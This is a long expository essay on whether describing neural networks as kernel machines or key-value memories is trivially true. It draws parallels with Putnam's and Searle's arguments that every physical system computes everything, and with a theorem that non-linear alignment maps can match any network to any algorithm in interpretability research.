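Many kernels are universal. Micchelli, Xu and Zhang (2006), in *Universal Kernels*, prove that a kernel is universal exactly when sums of its features can approximate every continuous function. They also show that kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs, and that remain positive definite in any number of dimensions, are all universal except those that give every pair of inputs the same similarity. They leave open how many stored points are needed for a given accuracy.

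Some familiar kernels are not universal. The kernel (1 + xx')² can produce only quadratic functions, however many points one stores. Steinwart shows that support vector machines, a standard kernel machine for classification, can perform arbitrarily badly with such polynomial kernels, even on easy problems without noise.

Steinwart's results imply that, under a universal kernel, a flat boundary in feature space can separate any finite set of distinct points labeled +1 or −1, however the labels are assigned. The boundary can also lie at almost the same distance from every point. The Gaussian kernel is universal, so a kernel machine that uses it can reproduce a network's yes-or-no answers on any finite test set, and it could do the same for answers decided by tossing a coin.

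This construction generally gives only an approximation on a bounded region, and in this respect it is weaker than the others, where a kernel or weight chosen to fit the function gives exact equality. For example, no finite sum of Gaussians equals f(x) = x on the whole number line, because the sum approaches zero far from the stored points and x does not. But an approximation is enough for the critic, because Domingos's title also claims only that networks are "approximately" kernel machines.

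Parhi (2026), in *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science*, calls "meaningless" the common explanation that deep learning succeeds because neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Any reasonable family of models can do the same, including polynomials, Fourier series, wavelets and kernel machines. Guo and colleagues observe that approximation theorems concern what networks can represent and do not explain why they generalise from limited data. If the ability to approximate any continuous function does not explain why networks work, it is hard to see how the fact that kernel machines can approximate networks could explain it, since kernel machines have the same general ability.

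### What the representer theorem covers

The representer theorem applies to far fewer functions than the constructions above. It can still look like a better argument for the kernel description, because it produces a weighted sum over the training examples with constant weights, and nobody has to pick the stored points.

Fix a kernel K. The functions with a finite kernel norm form a space H, which has an inner product ⟨f, g⟩ such that ⟨f, f⟩ = ‖f‖². For any input z, let K_z be the function that gives each input's similarity to z. These functions belong to H, and they have the convenient property that

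f(z) = ⟨f, K_z⟩

for every f in H. Reading off a function's value at z therefore amounts to taking an inner product with K_z.

Now let x_1, …, x_n be the training inputs, and look for the function in H that minimises

J(f) = C(f(x_1), …, f(x_n)) + h(‖f‖)

Here C measures how badly f fits the labels, and it may depend on f only through its outputs on the training inputs. The penalty h must never decrease as the norm grows. In *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces*, Dinuzzo and Schölkopf state that if J has a minimiser, it has one of the form Σ a_i K(x, x_i). If h strictly increases with the norm, every minimiser has this form.

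The proof drops a perpendicular. Let R be the set of all weighted sums of K_{x_1}, …, K_{x_n}. Any f in H splits into u + v, where u lies in R and v is orthogonal to everything in R. At a training input, v(x_i) = ⟨v, K_{x_i}⟩ = 0, so f and u have the same outputs on all the training data and therefore the same C. By Pythagoras,

‖f‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²

so u has a norm no larger than that of f, and its penalty is no larger either. Replacing f by u can therefore only lower J or leave it unchanged. If h strictly increases, the replacement lowers J whenever v is not zero, so a minimiser must have v = 0.

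The proof also shows what the theorem leaves out. H is usually full of functions for which v is not zero, and these are not weighted sums over the training examples. Take the kernel (1 + xx')² and the training inputs 0 and 1. Since K(x, 0) = 1 and K(x, 1) = (1 + x)², the weighted sums over the training examples are the functions a + c(1 + x)², for any numbers a and c. The straight line f(x) = x belongs to H but is not one of these. Its perpendicular split is

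u(x) = (2x + x²)/3 and v(x) = (x − x²)/3

Both the line and u give 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The squared norm of the line is 1/2, of which u contributes 1/3 and v contributes 1/6. So under this kernel, the function with the smallest norm through the two training points is the curve u, which reaches 8/3 at x = 2, rather than the line. If another method produces the line, the theorem does not express it as a sum over the training points 0 and 1.

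A trained neural network is in the same position as the line. The theorem describes the best fit under a kernel and penalty fixed beforehand, and ordinary network training is not designed to minimise any such kernel norm. The theorem also depends heavily on the penalty. Dinuzzo and Schölkopf prove a converse: for sufficiently broad families of fitting problems, and under mild technical conditions, only penalties that never decrease with the norm guarantee a solution of the form the theorem describes, whatever the data.

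To get from the representer theorem to "every function is a kernel machine", one has to bring back one of the freedoms described earlier. An additional stored point will rescue the line, since

x = ¼K(x, 1) − ¼K(x, −1)

but −1 was not a training input. Query-dependent weights would rescue it too. So would the made-to-order kernel K(x, x') = xx', although in that case H contains nothing except multiples of the line, and the search for the best function in H is not much of a search.

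### Representer theorems for deep networks

Several recent theorems about deep networks are also called representer theorems. Unser proves one for networks that learn the shape of each unit's activation function as well as the usual parameters, with a penalty on how sharply the activation functions bend. If an optimum exists, there is one in which every activation function consists of straight segments joined at bends, with at most M − 2 bends for M training examples. Training determines where the bends go, and they need not be at data points. In Unser's one-dimensional illustration, an optimal curve through five data points has a single bend at 1.5, where there is no data point. Unser contrasts this with kernel methods, which keep one stored point at each training example. Because the bends are adjustable parameters, this theorem doesn't support the idea that networks compare inputs with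 stored examples.

In *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025) prove that every deep network belongs to a function space they construct by composing kernels layer by layer. Conversely, on a finite set of N data points, every function in the space is a deep network with at most N units in each hidden layer. But they use "kernel" in a broader sense than usual. Their kernels take an input x and a point w from a second set, which need not resemble the inputs, and are neither symmetric nor positive definite. The only requirement is that the size of K(x, w) stay below the product of a quantity depending on x and a quantity depending on w, so practically any function qualifies. The result may well be valuable for its purpose, which is to find the right mathematical setting for deep networks. But because it applies to every deep network, trained or not, we cannot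 learn from it what training does to a network.

Shilton, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks*, give one result that holds for essentially any parameters and another that depends on training. The first writes a network as a product of features of its parameters and features of its input. The second, a representer theorem, describes layer by layer how one step of gradient descent without a penalty changes the network's function. It is exact for steps of finite size, and its kernel includes interactions between training examples that the tangent kernel leaves out. Like the path kernel theorem, it describes the effect of the training data on the network, so an arbitrary choice of parameters would not satisfy it.

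Parhi describes a general recipe that shows how such descriptions can be trivial. For any family of models with a penalty on its parameters, one can define the size of a function as the lowest penalty at which the family can produce it, taking a limit for functions that the family only approximates. Fitting the parameters is then equivalent to finding the best function under this measure of size. For kernel methods, mathematicians know what the measure is and can study it independently. For deep networks, Parhi notes that the equivalence holds "by construction" and that nobody yet knows how to characterise the measure or its space of functions. Until someone does, the equivalence only restates the training problem.

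### XOR as a kernel machine, three times

A function small enough to write out in full makes it possible to count how much each description excludes. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two true-or-false inputs and is true when exactly one of them is true. If −1 stands for true and 1 for false, the inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), and XOR is simply the product

f(x) = x₁x₂

With the custom-built kernel K(x, x') = f(x)f(x'), one stored example is enough. Since f(1, 1) = 1, the point (1, 1) gets the weight 1. The machine computes the XOR of the query, multiplies it by 1 and returns the result.

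The kernel K(x, x') = (x · x')², the square of the ordinary inner product, needs two stored examples. Give (1, 1) the weight 1/4 and (1, −1) the weight −1/4. The output is

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂

This looks more like a real comparison. A query whose two entries are equal has a similarity of 4 to the first stored example and 0 to the second, and these values are swapped when the entries differ.

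With a kernel that equals 1 when the two inputs match exactly and 0 otherwise, the machine must store all four examples, each with its correct output as its weight. It is then a lookup table that returns the weight of the stored example matching the query. It returns 0 for any other input, such as (0.5, 0.5), where x₁x₂ is 0.25. Parhi uses the same kind of fit, with "spikes" at the training points and zero everywhere else, to illustrate why learning from data requires restricting the functions one considers.

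There are 16 ways to assign an output of 1 or −1 to the four inputs. If one fixes the kernel and then tries to represent each of the 16 functions, leaving the constant b at zero and allowing any of the four inputs as stored examples, the kernels differ a great deal:

| Kernel, fixed in advance | Weights for XOR | Functions it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₁'x₂' (made to order for XOR) | 1 on (1, 1) | 2 of 16 |
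| (x · x')² | ¼ on (1, 1), −¼ on (1, −1) | 4 of 16 |
| 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | the correct output on each of the four inputs | 16 of 16 |

The squared inner product gives x and −x the same similarity to every input, so any kernel machine that uses it must give x and −x the same output. With two inputs that are each ±1, such a machine can represent only XOR, its opposite and the two constant functions. It cannot represent the function that returns x₁, for example. Learning that a function is a kernel machine with this kernel therefore rules out 12 of the 16 possible functions.

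The made-to-order kernel excludes even more functions once it is fixed, since it can produce only XOR and its opposite. It seemed trivial because we could cover all 16 functions by choosing a new kernel for each one. The lookup table covers all 16 without changing its kernel because it stores every possible input. The objection therefore applies to the freedom to choose after seeing the function, and a description without that freedom can be informative even if it has the same formula.

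### Any matrix as a perfect memory

Descriptions of networks as memories have the same weakness. Let W be any matrix, and let k_1, …, k_d be *orthonormal* keys, meaning that each has length 1 and that any two are perpendicular. Suppose there are as many keys as W has inputs. Any input x is then the sum of its components along the keys, Σ k_i (k_i · x), and multiplying by W gives

Wx = Σ (Wk_i)(k_i · x)

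or, written as an identity between matrices, W = Σ (Wk_i)k_iᵀ. The right-hand side is a key-value memory in which the key k_i has the value Wk_i. Its recall is perfect, since presenting k_i as the query gives a match of 1 with itself and 0 with every other key. The argument uses no fact about W, so it applies equally to a trained layer, a layer of random numbers and the matrix that rotates a picture on a screen.

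It also applies to any choice of orthonormal keys. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values are its columns, (2, 0) and (1, 3). With the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the values are (2, 2.4) and (−1, 1.8). For the query (1, 1), direct multiplication gives (3, 3). The second set of keys matches this query with strengths 1.4 and −0.2, and so the memory returns

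1.4 × (2, 2.4) − 0.2 × (−1, 1.8) = (3, 3)

The matrix is a perfect memory of both sets of associations, and of infinitely many others, because we can rotate the pair of keys by any angle. Saying that it has stored the association between (0.6, 0.8) and (2, 2.4) means only that it sends the first vector to the second, which we could have found by multiplying, and not that anyone or anything put the association there.

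Describing a linear layer as a memory of its training inputs and error signals is a stronger claim than this. The memory's keys, which are the training inputs, are usually not orthonormal, and nobody can recover them from the finished matrix. For example, the small layer described earlier reached the weights (0.3, −0.2) in two updates, but a single update with the input (3, −2) and error signal 0.1 would have produced the same weights. Both lists of updates are valid memories of the layer, but only the first records how it was trained.

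A network with two layers has the key-value form for an even simpler reason, which is that the form just gives new names to its matrices. Write [z]₊ for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. On the four XOR inputs,

x₁x₂ = [x₁ + x₂]₊ + [−x₁ − x₂]₊ − 1

This is a two-layer network with the keys (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each of which has the value 1, and an offset of −1. Since both keys are possible inputs, it is tempting to conclude that the network has memorised the two cases in which the entries are equal. But the network

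1 − [x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₁ + x₂]₊

gives the same four outputs, and its keys are the two cases in which the entries differ. A person can write down either network with a pencil, without any training, so neither has memorised anything. In this reading the keys and values are at least real parts of the network, unlike the orthonormal keys. But evidence that a key corresponds to something in the training data has to come from elsewhere, as it does in the experiments on what individual keys in a transformer respond to.

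### The path kernel theorem under the same test

The main theorem of *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* has two forms, and the objection affects them differently. In the form that looks like a kernel machine, the weights a_i(x) and the constant b(x) depend on the query, so this form would fit any function if nothing else constrained them. Courtois and colleagues find the weights' dependence on the query "difficult to interpret", though they do not call this form trivial.

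The theorem does constrain the weights, because each a_i(x) is an average of −ℓ_i′, the negative loss slope, over training, weighted by the tangent kernel between x and x_i. If that kernel stays positive throughout training, a_i(x) is a true average and lies between the smallest and largest values that −ℓ_i′ took. With a positive kernel, the weight of 24,300 in the Gaussian example could not arise unless the loss slope had been at least that large in magnitude at some point in training.

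The tangent kernel can become negative, however. Suppose again that training has two stages of length 1, and that −ℓ_i′ is 4 in the first stage and 1 in the second. If a query's similarity to the example is 1 in the first stage and −0.9 in the second, the path kernel is 0.1. The example contributes 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 to the output, so its weight has to be 31, although −ℓ_i′ never exceeded 4. If the second similarity is −1, the path kernel is zero and the contribution is 3, which no weight can produce. In such cases the weight compensates for a similarity score that has lost the relevant information, much as it does in the free-weight construction. The objection therefore counts against the claim that the network *is* a kernel machine with the path kernel.

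The other form is the identity that the proof reaches before dividing by the path kernel. It equates the change in the network's output with a sum of loss slopes multiplied by tangent-kernel similarities. The sum has no free weights, because the initial network, the training data, the loss and the length of training determine it. Replacing the network with some other function while keeping the same training history makes the equation false.

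The network f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows that even the general form of the identity can fail. Suppose both parameters start at zero and the only training input is (1, 0). The gradient of the output on this input is always (1, 0), so gradient descent can change w₁ but never w₂. The tangent kernel between a query and the training input is x₁, so every weighted sum over the training data is a multiple of x₁. If someone sets both parameters to 1 by hand, the network computes x₁ + x₂, which the formula cannot fit with any coefficients. The same restriction applies at each moment of training in a large network with more parameters than training examples, because the parameters can only move along combinations of the examples' gradients.

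With few parameters and many examples, the restriction can disappear. The one-parameter network f(x) = 3x equals 1.5 × K(x, 2), where K(x, x') = xx', whether training found the number 3 or a person typed it in. It also equals 3/7 × K(x, 7), although 7 was not a training example. Because any nonzero input gives a formula of this form, only the coefficient is informative. During training on the example 2, the loss slopes added up to 1.5. Had the network learned the same function from the input 1 with the desired output 3, they would have added up to 3. We cannot tell from the function alone which of these happened, so the identity contains information about the network's training history that its outputs do not.

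A critic can accept all this and still object that Domingos draws too much from the theorem. As Courtois and colleagues point out, the result applies to any learning machine trained by gradient descent. That includes a straight line fitted to two points, and a deep network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can learn nothing useful for new data. Guo and colleagues add that varying the learning rate during training only multiplies each moment's contribution by a factor. Most functions could not result from a given training history, but every model trained by gradient descent has some decomposition of this kind, so having one does not distinguish such models from each other. If the decomposition can explain why one network generalises and another does not, the explanation must come from their particular kernels and loss slopes.

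## The comparison with arguments that every physical system computes everything

In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a bucket of water in the sun might have the functional organisation of a human being. The water passes through an enormous number of molecular states, and if these are grouped suitably, the groups follow one another just as a person's internal states do. Choosing the groups requires already knowing how the person's states follow one another, much as constructing the made-to-order kernel requires knowing the function. Philosophers have debated this argument ever since, and some of their replies apply to neural networks better than others.

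The bucket is a problem for functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on how its internal states relate to its inputs, its outputs and each other, and not on what it is made of. In computational versions of the theory, the organisation that matters is that of a program. If a bucket of water has the same organisation as a person, then either the bucket has a mind or the person's mind doesn't come from that organisation.

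### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, which began as an address in 1990, Searle (2002) claims that the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

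Searle blames the way we define computers. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. A computer only needs states that we can treat as 0 and 1, so philosophers and psychologists have described computers made of water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese. But if being a computer only requires that someone could assign 0s and 1s to a thing's states, then everything is a computer.

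Hilary Putnam gave a more careful argument in 1988 about *finite automata*, abstract machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* illustrates it with an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that supposedly runs through ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:06. The rock's complete physical condition is labelled S0 at 12:00, S1 at 12:01, and so on. The rock is then defined to be in physical state *a* whenever its condition is S0, S2, S4 or S6, and in physical state *b* whenever it is S1, S3 or S5. According to the argument, the rock implements the automaton because it switches between *a* and *b* every minute, and ordinary physical causes take it from each condition to the next.

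The same six minutes also fit an automaton that runs through ABCABCA if S0, S3 and S6 are grouped as *a*, S1 and S4 as *b*, and S2 and S5 as *c*.

The construction works only if the rock never returns to an earlier condition. If S3 were the same as S0, for example, it could not belong to *b* while S0 belonged to *a*. Putnam argues that ordinary objects never repeat a condition exactly, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts this for the sake of argument, but he suspects that signals from several sources could sometimes cancel out and let an object repeat a condition.

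These automata have no inputs or outputs. Putnam admits that a rock can't implement an automaton that needs particular physical inputs and outputs, since it has no sense organs or limbs. But he thinks this does little to help functionalists. If an object does have the right outputs for every input, then by his argument its interior implements every algorithm that could lead from those inputs to those outputs. Two beings that behave alike could then never differ in their internal organisation, and functionalism would become behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

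### From universal implementation to triviality

Curtis-Trudel divides the argument into two steps. The first shows that every sufficiently complex physical system implements every computation. It relies on the *simple mapping account*, which holds that a system implements a computation whenever we can map the system's states onto the computation's states so that the transitions match.

Curtis-Trudel gets from this account to universal implementation with a technique from logic called Push-Through. Suppose a computation has three states and we have sorted a rock's physical states into three groups. We then pair each group with one of the computation's states and copy the transitions between those states to the groups, so that the two structures match exactly. This requires only enough physical states to form the groups, and physical systems have infinitely many. But copying the transitions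 does not by itself make the rock undergo them. The groups must also fit the sequence of states the rock actually goes through, which is why Putnam sorts the rock's states by the minute at which they occur.

The second step goes from universal implementation to triviality. Curtis-Trudel thinks the charge of triviality covers several failures, some of them descriptive. If universal implementation held, computational descriptions would have almost no empirical content, because nearly any physical system would satisfy them. Nobody would need to investigate a system to discover what it computes, since counting its states would be enough. Scientists would also have to classify rocks and walls as computers, alongside laptops and brains.

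Prediction would fail too. If a robot implements a certain pathfinding algorithm, we should be able to predict its route through an obstacle course. But if it implements every pathfinding algorithm at once, and these lead to different routes, we have no reason to expect one route over another. Whichever route the robot took, we could find an algorithm that fits it afterwards, but that fit would be worthless because it was guaranteed.

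The explanatory failures come from a lack of contrast. We might say that a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort n digits because it uses selection sort instead of the faster mergesort. This explains nothing if the laptop is also running mergesort. Likewise, we might say that healthy people grasp objects better than people with certain brain injuries because a healthy visual system computes depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. That explanation fails if injured visual systems, and even pails of water, compute the same thing.

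### Stricter conditions on implementation

Schweizer observes that most defenders of computational theories of mind agree that the simple mapping account is fatal to their theories if nothing restricts the mapping. They therefore add conditions. The most common is *counterfactual*, requiring that the system would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that never arose. Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock mirrors only a single run of the automaton. A real implementation would make its transitions reliably, whatever the surroundings, and would mirror every transition in the automaton's rules. If the rules also take C to D and D to C, the rock must have states that would make those transitions, even if it never enters them.

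This condition is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Chalmers points out that a system containing a clock would pass through its sequence of states reliably, and that another component with many possible settings would supply states for the runs that never happened. An object with both would still implement every automaton that has no inputs. Bishop avoids the objection by making a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace an automaton leaves when it executes a program on one given input. This claim doesn't depend on what would have happened with other inputs.

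Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong model, and that an automaton's states need more structure. In his *combinatorial state automaton*, a state is a list of components, like the contents of many memory cells, and each component's next value depends on the current values of the components. An implementation must have a separate physical part for each component, with the right dependencies between the parts. Ten components with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and the physical parts would have to make the right transition from any of them. Chalmers thinks very few physical systems, possibly including brains but not rocks, have the structure of a complex automaton of this kind.

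Shagrir accepts this but shows that a system can still perform more than one computation. Imagine an electronic gate with two inputs. It emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, under 2.5 volts if both are under 2.5 volts, and 2.5–5 volts otherwise. If "1" means anything above 5 volts, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If "1" means anything above 2.5 volts, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is. Both descriptions reflect the gate's real causal structure. Combining such gates could produce a system that implements two different complex automata at once. Chalmers had allowed for such cases and accepted that one physical object might have two minds.

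Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, presents the threat as a dilemma. The functional descriptions that functionalists rely on either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe its behaviour. He thinks functionalists can escape, but only if they revise the popular idea that functional description is independent of a system's physical makeup. If physical states can be grouped together only when they have something natural in common, then a system's physics constrains its functional description.

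Godfrey-Smith also doubts that structured states are enough without such a restriction. Chalmers could reply that every physical version of one component must work properly with every physical version of the others, which would rule out most contrived groupings. But Godfrey-Smith considers this too strict. An ageing animal can keep the same functional organisation while its parts change, whether or not it would behave properly with one part as it was in youth and the rest as they are in old age.

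Each of these responses has a drawback. Insisting on particular physical inputs and outputs moves functionalism towards behaviourism, and restricting the groupings makes functionalism less independent of physics. Some philosophers require the system's states to represent something, but they then need an account of representation that doesn't presuppose computation. Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that walls run Wordstar, but he thinks it wouldn't address the deeper problem that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one.

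### Many descriptions at once

Curtis-Trudel leaves the simple mapping account almost as it is and attacks the second step. He models his argument on a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege about a pile of playing cards. Asked for the number of "these", we can't answer until we know whether to count cards or packs. The number is 52 under the concept "card" and 1 under the concept "pack", and with enough ingenuity we could find a concept that gives almost any number. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because once we have decided to count cards, it is a fact that there are 52.

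The computational counterpart of Frege's concept is a *labelling scheme*, which sorts physical states into groups and assigns a computational value to each group. Curtis-Trudel proposes that a system implements a computation only relative to such a scheme. Putnam's rock implements the automaton ABABABA relative to one scheme and ABCABCA relative to another, but not both relative to the same scheme.

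Engineers have good reasons to prefer some schemes. They design modern digital circuits to have two stable states, one near 0 volts and one around 2 or 3 volts, so it makes sense to group a circuit's states around those two voltages. They can then test with a voltmeter whether a particular circuit computes AND. The right scheme for brains is an open scientific question, but researchers can look for groupings that respect what they know about neurons and fit the observed behaviour. Such a scheme doesn't apply to rocks, which have no neurons or firing rates, so it restores the contrast between brains and rocks.

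The same holds for kernels. In the XOR example, a kernel description could rule anything out only once the kernel was fixed.

Fixing the scheme isn't quite enough, though. Curtis-Trudel says that, given the scheme for an alternating automaton, we can predict that the rock will be in A next if it is in B now. But Putnam's grouping covers only the conditions S0 to S6. At 12:07 the rock is in S7, which has no label, so the scheme stops giving predictions just when they would become useful. Curtis-Trudel's advice on choosing between schemes offers an answer, since he recommends those that predict accurately in a wider range of situations, including new ones. That standard does more to rule out the rock than relativity to a scheme does.

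### What carries over to kernels

The groups and labels in Putnam's argument correspond to the kernel, stored examples and weights in the kernel redescription. In both cases, someone who already knows the target chooses them freely, and success is guaranteed. The two arguments differ in what they hold fixed and what they prove.

| | Putnam's rock | A network as a kernel machine |
|---|---|---|
| What we start from | the rock's physical conditions during one run | the network's output for every input |
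| What we may choose | how to group the conditions, and the label for each group | the kernel, the stored examples and the weights |
| Where the match holds | in that run | for every possible input |
| What the argument proves | the rock implements every automaton of this type | the network's function equals that of some kernel machine |

The last row makes the kernel argument look much weaker. In Putnam's argument, a rock implements every automaton, but no network equals every kernel machine. The kernel result is closer to the claim that every physical system implements some automaton or other. Chalmers accepts that claim without alarm, since a rock trivially implements a one-state automaton. It would be alarming only if someone inferred from it that rocks process information as brains do. Someone who infers that a network "memorises and compares" because it equals some kernel machine is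 making the same type of inference.

On the other hand, the kernel argument is harder to block. The standard counterfactual condition excludes Putnam's rock because the rock would not have followed the automaton's other transitions. An exact kernel redescription meets this condition, because the kernel machine would still have given the network's answer if the input had been different. This is true even of a contrived machine like the one that counted the letters in the names of numbers.

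The condition still counts somewhat against approximate redescriptions. The machine with two stored points and the kernel exp(2xx') came close to the line 2x near zero, but at x = 100 it returns about 639 instead of 200. A critic who relies on universal kernels therefore has to specify the inputs on which the outputs must match.

A counterfactual condition can therefore exclude contrived kernels only if it concerns something other than the input, such as the training data or the network's internal parts. Putnam's remarks about objects with the right inputs and outputs suggest why a condition on the internal parts might not help. If any algorithm that produces the right outputs counts as present inside the network, then so does the procedure of fetching stored examples and comparing them with the query. Repeating Chalmers's demand for separate parts with the right dependencies may not solve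 this problem, because that demand can also become trivial.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a method for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. One of the tasks it uses is hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. For two squares followed by a circle and a triangle, the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

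Suppose we suspect that part of the network holds the result for the first pair. We run the network on the squares, circle and triangle, but replace that part's activity with the activity it has on an input whose first two objects differ. The same change in the algorithm gives it "different" for both pairs, so its answer changes to yes. If the network's answer changes too, the swap has succeeded. The share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. This test goes well beyond comparing outputs, because it checks what the network would do if its internal activity were changed.

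But networks rarely keep one variable in one neuron, so researchers first translate a layer's activity into new coordinates, do the swap there, and translate the result back. The reversible function that does the translating is called the *alignment map*. In earlier work it was usually linear, little more than a rotation of the layer's activity. The method's definition doesn't require a linear map, and Sutter and colleagues asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function.

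They prove that some alignment map will then match any network to any algorithm, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always lead to different activity in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activity in that layer would produce that output.
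- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because a layer retains everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the algorithm's variable from the layer's activity and put it in its own coordinate, while the spare coordinate keeps whatever else is needed. After a swap, the map can translate the coordinates back into a pattern of activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give. Such a pattern always exists, by the third assumption. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and the rest of the network reads out the result, much as the made-to-order kernel does all the computation in its kernel machine.

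The fifth assumption makes the theorem closer to the kernel case than Putnam's rock is. Under this assumption, the network must already have the right outputs and the algorithm must produce the same ones, so "any algorithm" here means any algorithm that solves the task. The theorem is then much like Putnam's claim about objects with the right inputs and outputs, except that it also holds under a causal test of the network's interior.

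### How much the map has to do

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found in practice by training alignment maps of different complexity. The simplest left the neurons as they were, others were linear, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks.

The test of hierarchical equality used a small three-layer network that answered almost every question correctly. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs seemed to fit the first two layers much better than the third. With non-linear maps, it fit all three layers nearly perfectly. So a researcher's conclusion about where the network stores a variable could depend on the choice of map. The most complex maps were over 80 per cent accurate even when the network was in its random initial state and had learned nothing about equality.

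The second task was to name the recipient after a sentence introduces two people and one gives something to the other. Sutter and colleagues tested whether language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters could be aligned with an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. Randomly initialised models of every size reached 100 per cent accuracy under swaps. The two smallest models never learned the task even when fully trained, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm, though less well than when randomly initialised. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover these results, in which the map must have supplied an ability that the model lacked.

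Sutter and colleagues failed to match one algorithm to the network on hierarchical equality. The algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent whatever map they used. Further tests suggested that the network did retain the first object, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to a map that was not powerful enough. So even when the theorem guarantees that a map exists, finding it can be impractical.

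The most useful finding for defenders of such descriptions is that the map needed for a close fit became simpler as the model learned. The largest language model began to succeed at the naming task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly from the start, so its fit does not show whether the model had learned anything. As training went on, maps with only one or two layers came to fit perfectly as well. Linear maps approached a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

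Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps reveal the algorithm the model really uses, though they find it tempting. They also note that even a linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did. Researchers who restrict the map may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but without a restriction the test is trivial. Choosing a kernel involves a similar trade-off, since a narrow family of kernels may exclude the one that describes the network best, but if any kernel is allowed, one will always fit.

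In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Accuracy was low, so the map had fitted its training sentences without capturing anything that carried over to new ones.

### Prediction as the further requirement

Geiger and colleagues regard this theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument, and it applies to their own account. They hold that a system implements an algorithm if, after a suitable translation of the system's variables, the algorithm is a simplified but causally accurate model of the system. How strict this condition is depends on which translations count as suitable. If every translation does, then every network that meets the five assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

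They illustrate the worry with a circuit for hierarchical equality, a task that takes two pairs of inputs and answers yes exactly when both pairs match or both differ. The circuit computes both the final answer and whether the first pair matches directly from the four inputs. It never checks the second pair separately, but these two results together determine whether the second pair matches. So a reversible translation turns this circuit into one that checks each pair and then compares the results. Many people would deny that the original circuit works that way.

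Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a weak sense. On their view, causal explanation is about what would happen if we changed things, and the translation specifies which changes to the circuit would have the same effect as changing one of the algorithm's variables. These changes may be complicated, and may replace several of the circuit's functions at once, but they still let us control it. Sutter and colleagues' theorem can then be read as a method for controlling the circuit instead of as a problem.

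They also suggest that the maps are hard to find, and say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with multi-layered reversible networks. That matches the result for the algorithm that copies the first object, but for the other algorithms such maps reached nearly perfect accuracy. Difficulty alone therefore won't exclude contrived cases.

Their main answer is that implementing an algorithm in the weak sense does not make the algorithm a good explanation. The weak notion would probably be enough if we cared about only one network, at one time, on a fixed list of inputs. But we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child checks each pair and compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing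 up and down, provided the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, we will withdraw the explanation, however well it fitted the original trials.

A description can support such predictions only if the system handles new cases with the same procedure. Geiger and colleagues expect this when the algorithm's variables correspond to something native to how the system works, but not when finding them requires a contrived translation. They cite work in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables and could then predict a model's behavior on variants of a task where other prediction methods failed. The maps that failed on new names would not support such predictions.

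A kernel counts as predicting a network's outputs only if we can work out the kernel without already knowing those outputs. In one sense an exact redescription predicts perfectly, but we need the network's outputs to construct the made-to-order kernel. If we knew the outputs on only some inputs, we could construct a kernel that reproduced those, but we couldn't use it to predict the rest.

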